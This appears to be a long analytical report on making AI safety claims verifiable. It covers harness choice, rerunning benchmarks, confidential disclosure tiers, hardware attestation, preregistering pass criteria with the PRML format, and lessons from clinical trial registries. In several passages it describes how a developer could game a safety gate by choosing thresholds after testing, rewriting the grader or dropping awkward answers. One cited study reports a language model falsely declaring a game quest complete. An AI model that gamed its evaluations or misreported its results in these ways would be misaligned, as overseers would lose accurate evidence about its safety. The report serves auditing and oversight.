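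Both sides have a point. The standard harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, and the adapted one is closer to what OpenAI's customers can get. Mixing scores from the two exaggerates progress. OpenAI's listed score rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the standard-harness score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

For a safety claim, the choice of test setup depends on which error would be worse. If a developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous, a weak setup makes the claim look better supported than it is. The test should therefore use the strongest setup that users could plausibly assemble, and the claim's scope should describe that setup.

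### What happens when someone reruns a test

Batzner and colleagues tried to repeat some of HELM's published results. They ran three models on 14 benchmarks, converted the old and new results to the shared format, and compared the scores answer by answer. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs.

All three failures involved one benchmark, in which each question is whether two product listings describe the same item. The old and new runs used the same recipe and random seed, and each had 1,000 questions with identical ID numbers, but none of the questions were the same. A newer version of a common data-processing library had put the rows in a different order before the random selection. Software that compared the runs by ID number would have matched unrelated questions. The shared format also stores a hash of each question's content, and these hashes revealed the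 mismatch.

In another case, one model's published answers were blank and had scored zero because the model began each answer with a line break, which the harness treated as the signal to stop. The rerun, which used different serving software, produced ordinary text. The shared format made the blanks visible, but finding the cause required HELM's own files and source code.

A third benchmark had random variation built in. The old and new scores agreed about 92% of the time, which is roughly what its random settings would produce. If an answer has probability *p* of scoring 1, two independent runs agree with probability:

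```
p² + (1 − p)²
```

If each class-R request has a 0.55% chance of getting a prohibited answer from M, two honest runs of the same 2,000 requests would each find about 11 prohibited answers but disagree on about 22 requests. The runs would agree more if a few requests caused most of the failures. Either way, an auditor who reran M's test should compare the total counts, not the individual answers.

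Every Eval Ever builds on earlier efforts to make machine-learning research repeatable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 to encourage authors to be open about their code and data, and other major conferences adopted it. The Association for Computing Machinery awards separate badges for materials that are available and for materials that someone has reviewed or validated. Croissant, introduced in 2024, is a shared format for dataset metadata, much as Every Eval Ever is a shared format for results. Croissant's open design process was also the model for Every Eval Ever's.

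The spread of the checklist shows that conference organizers found it workable, but not that more results can be reproduced. Of the three, only the badges can indicate that someone else did the checking. For M, "the prompts are available" and "an independent team got 9 prohibited answers in 2,000" should be separate entries.

### When the evidence can't be public

Some evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as the 11 answers in M's companion file if class R were requests for help with nerve agents. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure for safety claims in NeurIPS papers and tie each tier to the strength of the claim it can support.

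| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and reasons for the redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside; the public gets the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only |

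Authors would start with a claim inventory, which lists every safety claim in the paper with its scope, the materials needed to evaluate it, its tier and its remaining uncertainty. A paper can contain claims from all three tiers, as in an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues. One claim, about a dangerous-capability threshold, relies on 2,400 confidential prompts and goes to the panel. Another, about refusals on a public test, is open to everyone. A third, that 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation in incidents, is restricted and can't justify a release.

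The second claim in that example also wrongly describes a change in the refusal rate from 71% to 94% as a reduction. Software could catch this error if the direction of change were in a separate field.

Under the rule, M's developer could publish its counts and show the prompts and answers to the panel. If the developer showed them to nobody, it could still report 11 prohibited answers in 2,000, but a release gate couldn't rely on that figure. The claim might be true, but outsiders would have only the developer's word for it.

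The panel would have five to seven members from universities and government AI safety institutes, none of whom could have worked with the paper's authors in the previous five years. A single reviewer could handle confidential material that isn't hazardous. The pilot would cover at most five papers per conference, far less than product releases would require, since annotators found 74 claims in GPT-5's system card alone.

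Relying on a conference to apply the tiers is also a weakness, because developers announce releases on their own websites and don't need a conference's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers value the legitimacy of peer review, which is true for research papers but less convincing for safety claims made at launch. A regulator or large buyer could apply the same tiers with more force by refusing to act on restricted evidence.

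### Proving that a test ran without revealing it

Confidential review requires trust in whoever ran the test, but hardware can reduce some of that need. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what happens inside. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes one for public agencies that score grant applications with a language model's help. Applicants shouldn't see the scoring rules, but an auditor should be able to confirm that the agency used the declared ones. The paper builds on earlier work that ran AI safety benchmarks in the same kind of environment.

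For M, the process could run as follows:

1. The auditor obtains trusted hashes of M 3.1, its configuration, R-suite 4 and the grader, and sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The processor loads the software into the isolated environment and computes a hash of what it loaded.
3. The processor signs that hash and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old report.
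4. The test runs inside the environment, which signs the results together with the time and the hashes of the inputs.
5. The auditor checks the signatures, the random number and the hashes.

The auditor would then have good evidence that this test ran on this model and produced these results, without seeing the model's weights. Nobody would need to rerun the test, which helps when the developer has withdrawn the model or when the model's answers vary at random.

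Bicakci emphasizes that the proof doesn't show that the output was fair or correct. It also doesn't rule out a bad grader or repeated private testing. Customers might receive a different configuration from the one tested, so the live service would need to produce attestation reports too. Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker and whoever supplied the reference hashes.

A zero-knowledge proof does not rely on special hardware. It is a mathematical proof that a computation was correct, and anyone can verify the proof without repeating the computation or seeing its private inputs. In principle, M's developer could prove that M produced certain answers while keeping both the model and the prompts secret.

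The main difference between trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs is how much computation they need. Microsoft already offers a service that runs language models in trusted environments, so the hardware approach is close to ordinary practice. In April 2026 Bicakci judged zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and expected them to become practical only in the medium to long term. The time and memory these proofs need depend heavily on the model's design and the length of the text. Proving a small step, such as the count of prohibited answers in a sealed list of grades, would take far less computation, but auditors worry least about that step.

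### The redactions in METR's assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows the limits of these methods. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the assessment.

The evidence behind that estimate would probably belong in the controlled tier, because an independent evaluator saw it and the public was told the conclusion and the reason for the secrecy. But the company under assessment chose what to redact. Since much of that material could be interpreted in several ways, another qualified evaluator might have reached a different estimate, and outsiders can't tell how different.

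Attestation could confirm that a figure came from particular data and code, but it would help little here because the uncertainty is about what the figures mean. A second evaluator could help more by reading the same unredacted material and writing down an estimate before seeing METR's. Anthropic could also publish a hash of the full assessment and a date for reviewing the redactions. Information that would help a competitor this year may be harmless in two years, and readers could then use the hash to check that the released version is the one METR wrote.

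The case also exposes a problem with the restricted tier. Suppose Anthropic had announced that its research had sped up enough to cross a danger threshold, but had shown nobody the evidence. Under the rule Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, that claim would count only as context, as would a claim that the threshold was still far away. But a company has less reason to invent a warning about itself than a reassurance, and ignoring a true warning could do much more harm than heeding a false one. The rule therefore makes more sense for claims that a system is safe than for claims that it might not be.

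## Fixing the pass criteria before the test

According to M's record, the developer fixed the gate on 12 October and added the results on 2 November, but both dates come from the developer. The record would look the same if the developer had run the test first, got an upper bound of 0.91%, and then chosen a limit of 1% rather than 0.9%, which M would have failed.

The threshold, metric and dataset usually appear in the same document as the result. Even when everyone is honest, nothing in that document shows whether they were set before the test. The Manifund funding request discussed earlier, for a tool that timestamps pass criteria, describes the difficulty of showing that a model which "passed at 85%" had that target before the run. Preregistration, which medicine and psychology adopted long before AI developers did, is a way to establish the order.

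### How the Pre-Registered ML Manifest works

Cüneyt Öztürk, who wrote that request, designed the Pre-Registered ML Manifest (PRML), an open file format for recording a test's pass criteria before anyone runs the test. Öztürk has a commercial interest in PRML, because the company Falsify OÜ sells services built around it. Most of what follows about the format comes from Öztürk's writing, including the documentation for falsify, PRML's free command-line tool.

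A manifest has nine required fields. For M's gate, with the identifier and hash shortened, they might be:

```yaml
version: "prml/0.1"
claim_id: "019a...0007"
created_at: "2026-10-12T09:00:00Z"
metric: "prohibited_answers_in_2000"
comparator: "<="
threshold: 12
dataset:
  id: "R-suite-4"
  hash: "5c1e...a907"
seed: 42
producer:
  id: "exampledev"
```

The limit of 12 is the same gate in another form, since 12 is the highest count in 2,000 that keeps the upper bound under 1%. The seed fixes any random choices the test software makes. From here the process has five steps:

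1. Software converts the manifest to canonical text, which means that the same nine values always produce the same bytes. It sorts the keys alphabetically, for example, so the order in which the developer typed them makes no difference.
2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of those bytes. Changing the threshold from 12 to 13 would give a completely different hash.
3. An independent timestamp authority signs the hash together with the time. The developer can also enter it in Rekor, a public log. A sealed option publishes only the hash and the timestamps, which keeps the criteria private for the time being.
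4. The developer runs the test and enters the result, say 11.
5. The software recomputes the hash. If it differs from the recorded one, the verdict is TAMPERED. If it matches, the software compares the result with the threshold and returns PASS or FAIL. As with M's original gate, a FAIL doesn't show that the claim is false.

In the documentation's example, a model with an accuracy of 0.934 passes a threshold of 0.85. If someone then lowers the threshold to 0.80, the verdict becomes TAMPERED, even though 0.934 passes both thresholds. Each verdict has its own exit code, so an automated release process can stop on anything but a PASS. An honest correction, such as dropping mislabelled test items, goes in a new manifest that contains the old one's hash.

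### An unaltered manifest with an empty dataset

Öztürk works through a claim of at least 87% accuracy in *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, posted under the name sk8ordie84. The claim concerns the 2012 validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The example manifest gives the dataset's hash as `e3b0c442...b855`, which is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file and which programmers often use as a placeholder. Öztürk nevertheless locks the manifest, enters an accuracy of 87.6% and gets a PASS. The same hash appears beside a credit-default dataset in another of Öztürk's articles, *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*.

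The software is working correctly, since the hash has the right length and characters and nobody edited the manifest after locking it. The only way to check whether the hash belongs to the photographs is to hash them. The tutorial lists this among the steps for an independent verifier, and the current tool can compute the hash from the dataset file when it creates a manifest, but the short demonstration skips the check. PRML could reject this one well-known hash, but a developer could still enter any other 64 characters in the right format, and software without the dataset could not detect the mismatch.

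The test result is just as easy to get wrong, because the person who runs the command types it in by hand. *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* describes an adapter that checks the test run's log instead, though the developer still supplies the log.

*ERC-8412*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, makes a similar point about payment for work done by AI agents. A matching hash proves that the buyer received the file the seller committed to, but not that the file is any good, since the hash of a useless report would match too.

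### Tests and adoption of PRML

If two programs wrote the same number differently in the canonical text, they would compute different hashes, and an honest developer could get the verdict TAMPERED. Öztürk therefore wrote four versions of the software, in Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust. As of mid-November 2026, all four produced identical bytes on 21 published test cases. The tests also include 114 edge cases and 60 faulty inputs that the software must reject, although the Go and Rust versions are tested on only 38 of the 60 because they don't read YAML.

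In *I implemented PRML in two languages*, Öztürk explains that nobody can tell a specification with only one implementation apart from that implementation's bugs. Writing more implementations exposed errors in the specification. But Öztürk wrote all four, with heavy use of AI coding assistants, so they could share a misunderstanding. A second Manifund request acknowledges this and asks for money for an outsider to try to break the format and the registry. No independent implementation existed by mid-November.

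On 3 September 2026, PRML got an official media type, a label in the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) register that identifies a file's format to software. IETF's *Media Type Registration* (2026) specifies that a registration of this kind does not imply endorsement or indicate that the format is adequate for any purpose.

There is very little evidence that anyone else uses PRML. In May, Öztürk used it to lock a prediction that at least three independent contributors would comment on the project's next version within two weeks. *Lock #2* (sk8ordie84, 2026) reports that none did. Two days before the deadline, an audit also found that the public registry showed eight producers when the correct number was two. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the Inspect adapter among its extensions, and CycloneDX has reserved a namespace for PRML data, but the falsify documentation warns against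 counting such listings as adoption.

The project has another test due on 1 February 2027. It will go into maintenance mode unless a relying party requires a PRML receipt, someone pays for an engagement that uses PRML, or another framework builds PRML in. The deadline was originally 1 December 2026, and only adoption by another framework counted. Öztürk disclosed the change, which postponed the test and made it easier to pass.

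### Did the test come after the criteria?

The timestamp proves that the manifest existed by a certain time, but it doesn't show when the test ran. A developer could run the test on Monday, write a manifest to fit the result on Tuesday, get a genuine timestamp for it, and report a PASS on Wednesday. The falsify documentation states this limitation, and Öztürk's first funding request sets aside $13,000 for linking the manifest to the run, more than for any other task. The tool now has commands for this, but its documentation still states that a receipt doesn't show the run came after the timestamp.

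In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) tried to use the run logs as evidence that the decision rules came before the results. Each log records the exact code revision used and whether there were uncommitted changes. For the second series of tests, Bronder committed the decision rules 18 seconds before starting the main run, and the run's log records that revision. Faking this order would mean fabricating hours of model output. But Bronder controlled the computer, and an earlier run without a log would have left no trace. Bronder also discloses that the rules for the first series date from the middle of its run, before anyone had read the samples, and that one smaller run had uncommitted changes.

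*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a way to guard against p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Researchers settle their procedure on current models and register it, along with a rule for which future models qualify. They then run the procedure on the first eligible model to come out. Because that model didn't exist when they registered the procedure, they couldn't have secretly tested it beforehand.

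Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no effect to find, using 11 configurations that varied the prompt, the randomness settings and the number of items per request. In one task, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so a configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of them as AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, and a configuration counted as a hack if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

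They ran these on 14 existing models, fixed the protocol on 25 March 2026, and then tested six models released later. The table shows how often a hack that worked on one model failed on the next usable one. The first three rows split the published results by date.

| Where the hack failed to carry over | Peer reviews | Food diaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 14 existing models | 14 of 20 | 19 of 27 | 33 of 47 (70%) |
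| From the last existing model to the first new one | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Among the six new models | 2 of 2 | 8 of 11 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| All 20 models | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) | 49 of 67 (73%) |

The second row shows the preregistered test. It agrees with the earlier results, but seven cases are too few to show that the protocol did better on new models. The last existing model, GPT 5.4, wasn't on the preregistered list of pilot models. Using GPT 5.3 instead gives five out of five, so the substitution made the result look slightly worse, if anything.

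Much of this protection may come from chance results failing to repeat. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, and Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59. In the diary task, 24% of the usable combinations of model and configuration reached 53%. If a hack's success on one model were unrelated to its success on the next, it would fail on the next about 76% of the time, close to the observed 73%. Filtering out flukes is still worthwhile, but fresh data on the same model might do it as well.

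Thomas and colleagues also tried two strategies in which a less scrupulous researcher registers whichever configuration has worked best so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks under both. It also detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model did. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days. Registering a configuration in advance remains necessary even when models improve, because four of the six new models still had at least one configuration that worked as a hack, and someone free to search every configuration could have found it.

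M's developer can't use this protocol as it stands, because the claim is about M 3.1, not the next model. An outside tester could use it by fixing the pass criteria before anyone outside the company has access to M 3.1. A regulator could require the developer to fix the criteria before training ends, but would need evidence of when training ended.

### What to fix besides the threshold

Bronder's results suggest that fixing only the threshold leaves out some of the most important choices. In the study, a language model played a text adventure and eventually had to declare its quest complete or unreachable. The game ended automatically when a player succeeded, so any declaration of "complete" was false. On four identical games, each played ten times, the model gave one of these two verdicts in 38 of 40 runs. When Bronder added a third option, "incomplete", it gave one of the original two in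 only 7 of 40. In a separate comparison, adding a sentence that explained how to win reduced false verdicts from 18 of 59 games to none of 58.

None of PRML's nine required fields covers the system prompt, the grader or the answers a model may give. M's developer could lock the limit of 12 and then change the grader's rubric until the count fell below it. The more demanding template by Thomas and colleagues calls for the full prompts and settings, the statistical tests, and the rules for identifying and handling invalid answers. The rules on invalid answers matter for M because throwing out a few awkward answers could turn a count of 13 into 12.

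Researchers also have to follow the plan, and a timestamp can't show whether they did. For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained sixty small systems, each made of four linked modules, to see whether restricting what each module could read would help the system combine operations in new ways. Marincat deposited the protocol and decision rules before training, with third-party snapshots. The plan was to evaluate nothing until all sixty systems had finished, but the software scored each one as it finished. Marincat therefore saw results before correcting an error in the number of test cases and before issuing the verdict. Some audit records were also missing.

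The breach probably didn't change the main finding. Restricted reading had to be more accurate by at least 0.20 in at least 11 of the 12 matched pairs. It met that threshold in all 12, and the smallest advantage was 0.39. The correction changed only the case count for a diagnostic, from 1,224 to 2,448. An influence on smaller decisions is harder to rule out, because the records that might have allowed a check are missing. Marincat's candour counts in the study's favour, as does reporting that a previous study failed its own criteria by scoring 0.6988 against a minimum of 0.70. But a reader who had only the locked criteria and final scores would not have learned of the breach.

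### A gate for discoveries by AI agents

The Discovery Certification Protocol, from Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, applies fixed criteria to AI agents that do research. Before the agent starts, its operators register the task, model, budget, baseline, stopping rules and statistical analysis. The first gate then tests whether the result is a useful improvement:

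```
lower confidence bound on (agent's score − baseline's score)
    ≥ smallest useful gain
```

Suppose the smallest useful gain is 0.10. An agent that beats the baseline by 0.15 still fails if the lower bound on its gain is 0.08. M's gate uses the upper bound instead, because lower rates are better for M. Both gates use the less favorable bound so that a lucky result in a small test isn't enough to pass.

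A second gate tests whether fresh agents can reach the same score from the starting information, without the original agent's history or any new measurements. If even one succeeds, the claim fails. If none of 96 succeeds, the upper bound on their success rate at 99% confidence is 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or 4.68%, just under the protocol's limit of 5%. There could still be another route to the score. If fresh agents would succeed 1% of the time, all 96 would fail in about 38% of audits.

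Ning and colleagues ran the protocol on two real datasets, one about yachts and one about radar signals. Each had 16 possible combinations of data-processing choices. The agent knew the results for two, measured eight more and predicted the other six. It passed both gates on both datasets, and the fresh agents made no recoveries in 96 attempts. They had only the two known results and had to guess the other 14, which makes the lack of recoveries less surprising. The trials also tested the lower confidence bound only weakly, because the final evaluation covered every case and gave exact averages.

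The original result did not repeat reliably either. When Ning and colleagues restarted the agent with real measurements, it reached its earlier score in 9 of 30 trials on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data. An optional third gate, which compares real feedback with uninformative feedback, was inconclusive for both datasets. Ning and colleagues ran all the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, because the protocol allows only an independent authority to issue them.

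### Permission to publish one exact version

Even if a developer fixes the criteria and runs the test properly, the published claim may differ from the approved one. The September 2026 protocol by Tiltack and colleagues is meant to prevent this with a permit to publish one exact version once. Six checks must pass first. They cover the evidence, the test runs and files, the disclosure of measurements, human approval, the match between the approved record and what readers see, and the handling of later corrections. Each check returns proof that it passed, a specific counterexample, or a statement of what nobody can verify. Strong evidence can't make up for a missing approval, and any edit that changes the meaning requires a new permit.

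The protocol also checks the order of events, and rejects even a genuinely signed approval if its timing makes it invalid. A similar rule in M's record could void the gate if the developer registered it after the test began, provided that an independent party supplied both times.

Tiltack and colleagues tested the design with formal models, which are simplified versions of the protocol that software can explore exhaustively. The software reached 110,764 distinct states without finding a violation, and 76 deliberately unsafe configurations all triggered the expected response. An in-house check also matched all 183 expected outcomes. These tests show the rules are consistent and catch faults the designers thought of. No outside team has yet built the protocol from its specification, and no publisher has tried it.

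Even a permit system that worked perfectly would preserve bad decisions as well as good ones. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which an automated checker accepted 291 of 302 answers that had been labelled as unsupported. Tying each acceptance to the exact wording of its answer would have left all 291 errors in place.

ERC-8412 applies a simpler version of the all-must-pass rule to payments. The buyer registers a list of required and optional items before the work begins, and the verifier later marks each one. The blockchain software won't record the work as satisfactory if a required item is unmet. Outside reviewers soon found gaps in the draft. In one case, the rules allowed no verdict at all because the work met every required item but too few optional ones, one of which didn't apply. PRML could benefit from similar outside review.

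### When an assessment plan already fixes the criteria

Öztürk's best objection came from the assurance firm that said its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That is probably enough for the firm and its client. They both have the plan and know when they agreed to it, and the plan can cover the grader, the exclusions and the system's configuration in far more detail than PRML's nine fields can. Converting the threshold to PRML would add little for them.

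The plan is less useful to a regulator, insurer or later buyer who wasn't part of the agreement. They may never see it, and if they do, they have to trust the firm and its client about when it was written and whether anyone changed it. Both may prefer a pass, since the client wants to sell its product and the firm wants to keep the client. An accredited firm that keeps dated records open to inspection could earn that trust without cryptography.

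A firm that wants to give outsiders stronger evidence could hash the whole plan and have an independent authority timestamp it before testing begins. The plan could stay confidential until a regulator asks for it. This wouldn't require PRML, although a shared format would help software compare many plans. The timestamp wouldn't show that the test came later, so the firm would still have to control access to the system or keep a reliable log of its runs. If PRML attracts no customers by February, that could be because private plans already meet most of the demand, or because few buyers or regulators have started asking for proof.

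## Clinical trial registries and preregistration in science

Medicine has far more experience than AI with fixing criteria in advance. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling participants, and a 2007 US law required many sponsors to post their results in the same registry. Several teams have since compared what researchers registered with what they published. Registration made selective reporting easier to catch and may have reduced it. But many sponsors did not post results as required, and the US regulator went years without fining any of them.

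### What a trial record contains

The largest registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the US National Library of Medicine. By July 2024 it held more than 500,000 studies (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*).

Suppose a university wants to test a new blood pressure drug. A staff member enters the trial in a web form, and the registry gives it a permanent identifier. The form has fields for the trial's purpose, design, locations, eligibility criteria and primary outcome. The primary outcome is the main measure the researchers will use to judge the drug, such as "change in systolic blood pressure from the start of treatment to week 12". Anything else they plan to measure, such as headaches or kidney function, is a secondary outcome.

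Sponsors and researchers supply all of this information themselves, as Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Registry staff review the mandatory fields, and a "History of Changes" page shows every later edit. If the university switched from week 12 to week 8 after seeing the data, readers could find the old version and the date of the change. When the trial ends, the sponsor adds tables of results, including deaths and other adverse events. The library reviews these tables too, but its reviewers don't have the patients' files, so they can't tell whether the numbers are true.

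Most of these fields have a counterpart in M's record.

| Trial record | M's claim record |
|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | `id` |
| Primary outcome and its time point | `claim` and `grader` |
| Eligibility criteria, treatment and locations | `scope` |
| History of Changes | `history` |
| Results tables | `evidence` |
| No standard field | `falsifier`, `gate` and `expires` |

The last row shows a real difference, because the university has to register what it will measure but not how large a fall in blood pressure would count as a success.

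### How registration became compulsory

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, mainly to help people with serious illnesses find trials. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone if they wanted to publish it in a member journal.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 added a duty to post results within a year of the primary completion date, when the last participant has the final visit needed to measure the primary outcome. People disagreed for years about which trials the act covered, and the detailed rule that settled the question took effect in January 2017.

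The legal requirement to report trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov is unusually easy for software to apply, because its criteria for coverage are tied directly to fields in the registry (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*). Anyone can download the whole registry in a machine-readable format and work out which trials have results due. The law also makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor whose trial looks overdue because of a wrong date has still broken the law. One relevant field, which records whether a trial is part of certain applications to the regulator, remains confidential. DeVito and colleagues excluded any trial for which that field would have been decisive.

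The law is less strict than the journals' policy. It allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, and it covers only a minority of studies, exempting early safety trials, observational studies and tests of behavioural treatments. Califf and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimate that the rule covers under 15% of the studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023. In February 2020 a US federal court extended the duty to post results to trials from 2007 to 2017. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 of their trials that had no results in the US registry in October 2020. Only four were listed as covered by the law in the tracking data it used, but those data didn't yet reflect the ruling, so the true number was probably much higher.

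### Registered outcomes against published ones

Outcome switching means publishing different outcomes from the ones in a study's original plan without saying so. If researchers measured 20 outcomes and reported only the one that came out best, readers would mistake a lucky result for a planned one. A public record of the original plan lets readers detect the switch.

An early check covered 323 randomized trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, all published in leading journals in 2008. Researchers had registered only 147 (46%) with a clear primary outcome before the trial ended. Of the other 176, 89 had no registry entry, 48 had an entry made after the trial ended, and 39 had an entry without a clear primary outcome. Some of these trials probably began before the journals' 2005 policy, which would explain part of the shortfall.

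Among the 147 properly registered trials, 46 (31%) showed some discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. The effect of the switch could be determined in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result. If switches were equally likely to favour or work against significance, 19 or more of the 23 would favour it about 0.1% of the time. Researchers could have produced this pattern by choosing outcomes that gave significant results. Journ
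 selection could also have produced it, since some teams may have changed their outcomes for innocent reasons and then found it easier to get into a leading journal if the result was significant.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked at what journals do when someone points out a switch. They examined every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the trial's original protocol or, if that wasn't public, with the registry entry from before the trial began. They accepted any change that the article disclosed, because researchers often have good reasons for changes. They sent the journal a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with undisclosed discrepancies.

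| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |

Across all 67 trials, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without identifying them as new. The percentages for individual journals are less reliable. The *BMJ*'s 25%, for example, is one outcome out of four.

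Editors at *Annals* objected that registry entries were vague and often outdated, and editors at *JAMA* considered errors in them the registries' responsibility. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves, which had taken the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial.

Comparing registered outcomes with reported ones can be hard even for specialists. One hepatitis C trial had a registered outcome called SVR4, meaning that the virus is undetectable four weeks after treatment ends. The *New England Journal* insisted that its article had reported this outcome, and pointed to a figure for week 4. But treatment lasted 12 weeks, so that figure came from the fourth week of treatment. A record with separate fields for the number of weeks and the event they are counted from would have let a program detect the mismatch easily.

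COMPare's totals don't measure how often readers drew a wrong conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues chose not to judge whether a discrepancy mattered, and *Annals* maintained that the ones it reviewed would not have changed anyone's interpretation of the trials. Lack of space and poor record-keeping could explain many missing secondary outcomes, though lack of space is a weak excuse for articles that added five unplanned outcomes. The project is stronger evidence about the journals, all five of which were listed as endorsing a reporting guideline that requires authors to disclose changes to outcomes.

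Discrepancies between registry entries and published articles have persisted. In *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, Vuković and Pranić (2025) compared the two for 258 trials of anaesthetic drugs and found at least one discrepancy in every trial. The registry and the article differed on serious adverse events in 62% of trials, often because the article didn't mention that there had been none.

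Only the reporting of deaths improved over time, and it did so after the registry gave deaths their own field. Part of that improvement comes from how Vuković and Pranić measured it. They counted deaths as unreported unless the sponsor gave a number, which could be zero, and older trials had no obvious place to enter a zero. But the missing zeros also affected readers, who couldn't tell an empty space from a trial in which nobody died.

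### Fewer positive results

Fewer trials should succeed if researchers can no longer choose their outcomes after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for this drop in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. There was a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and in two of the 25 published later (8%).

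None of the earlier trials was in the registry before publication, and all the later ones were. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Their researchers might have presented that benefit as the main finding if they hadn't already declared a primary outcome.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Kaplan and Irvin list several things besides registration that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, and it may have favoured questions whose answers were uncertain. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that a shift away from placebo comparisons was responsible, since the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed (60% before and 64% after). They say their design can't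 establish a cause.

Easier targets in earlier trials may explain some of the gap in success rates, but probably not all of it. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug can improve without preventing heart attacks. Among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

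The dates are a bigger problem for the registration theory. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened, which means many of them had probably enrolled patients long before anyone could register them. Registration could still have stopped those researchers from changing the primary outcome once they saw the results, but it can't have influenced their original choice of outcome.

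A Registered Report is a stronger form of preregistration, in which a journal reviews the question and methods and agrees to publish the article before the researchers collect any data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology articles and examined the first hypothesis in each. The data supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

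Researchers may save Registered Reports for riskier ideas, or use them to retest findings they already doubt. Either habit would lower their success rate without any change in honesty, but neither would explain why the ordinary rate is as high as 96%. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of the results would be positive. Psychology studies are notorious for low power, which makes 96% hard to believe, as Scheel argues in *Positive result rates in psychology*. Some negative results must be going unpublished or being turned into positive ones.

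Registered Reports combine a fixed plan with a promise to publish, so the 44% doesn't show what a fixed plan would achieve alone. A registry alone includes no such promise. An AI developer that registered M's gate and then failed it could say nothing, unless someone had a duty to post the result and someone else checked.

### Late and missing results

DeVito and colleagues measured how often sponsors complied with the duty to post trial results. In September 2019 they ran their software on the registry's 316,342 trials and identified 4,209 whose results were due under the 2017 rule. Sponsors had submitted results for 2,686 of these trials (64%) and had done so on time for 1,722 (41%). Trials run by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%.

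The software can't determine why results are missing. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary has accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), a post on an FDA law blog, accepts that this may sometimes happen but mostly blames missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist.

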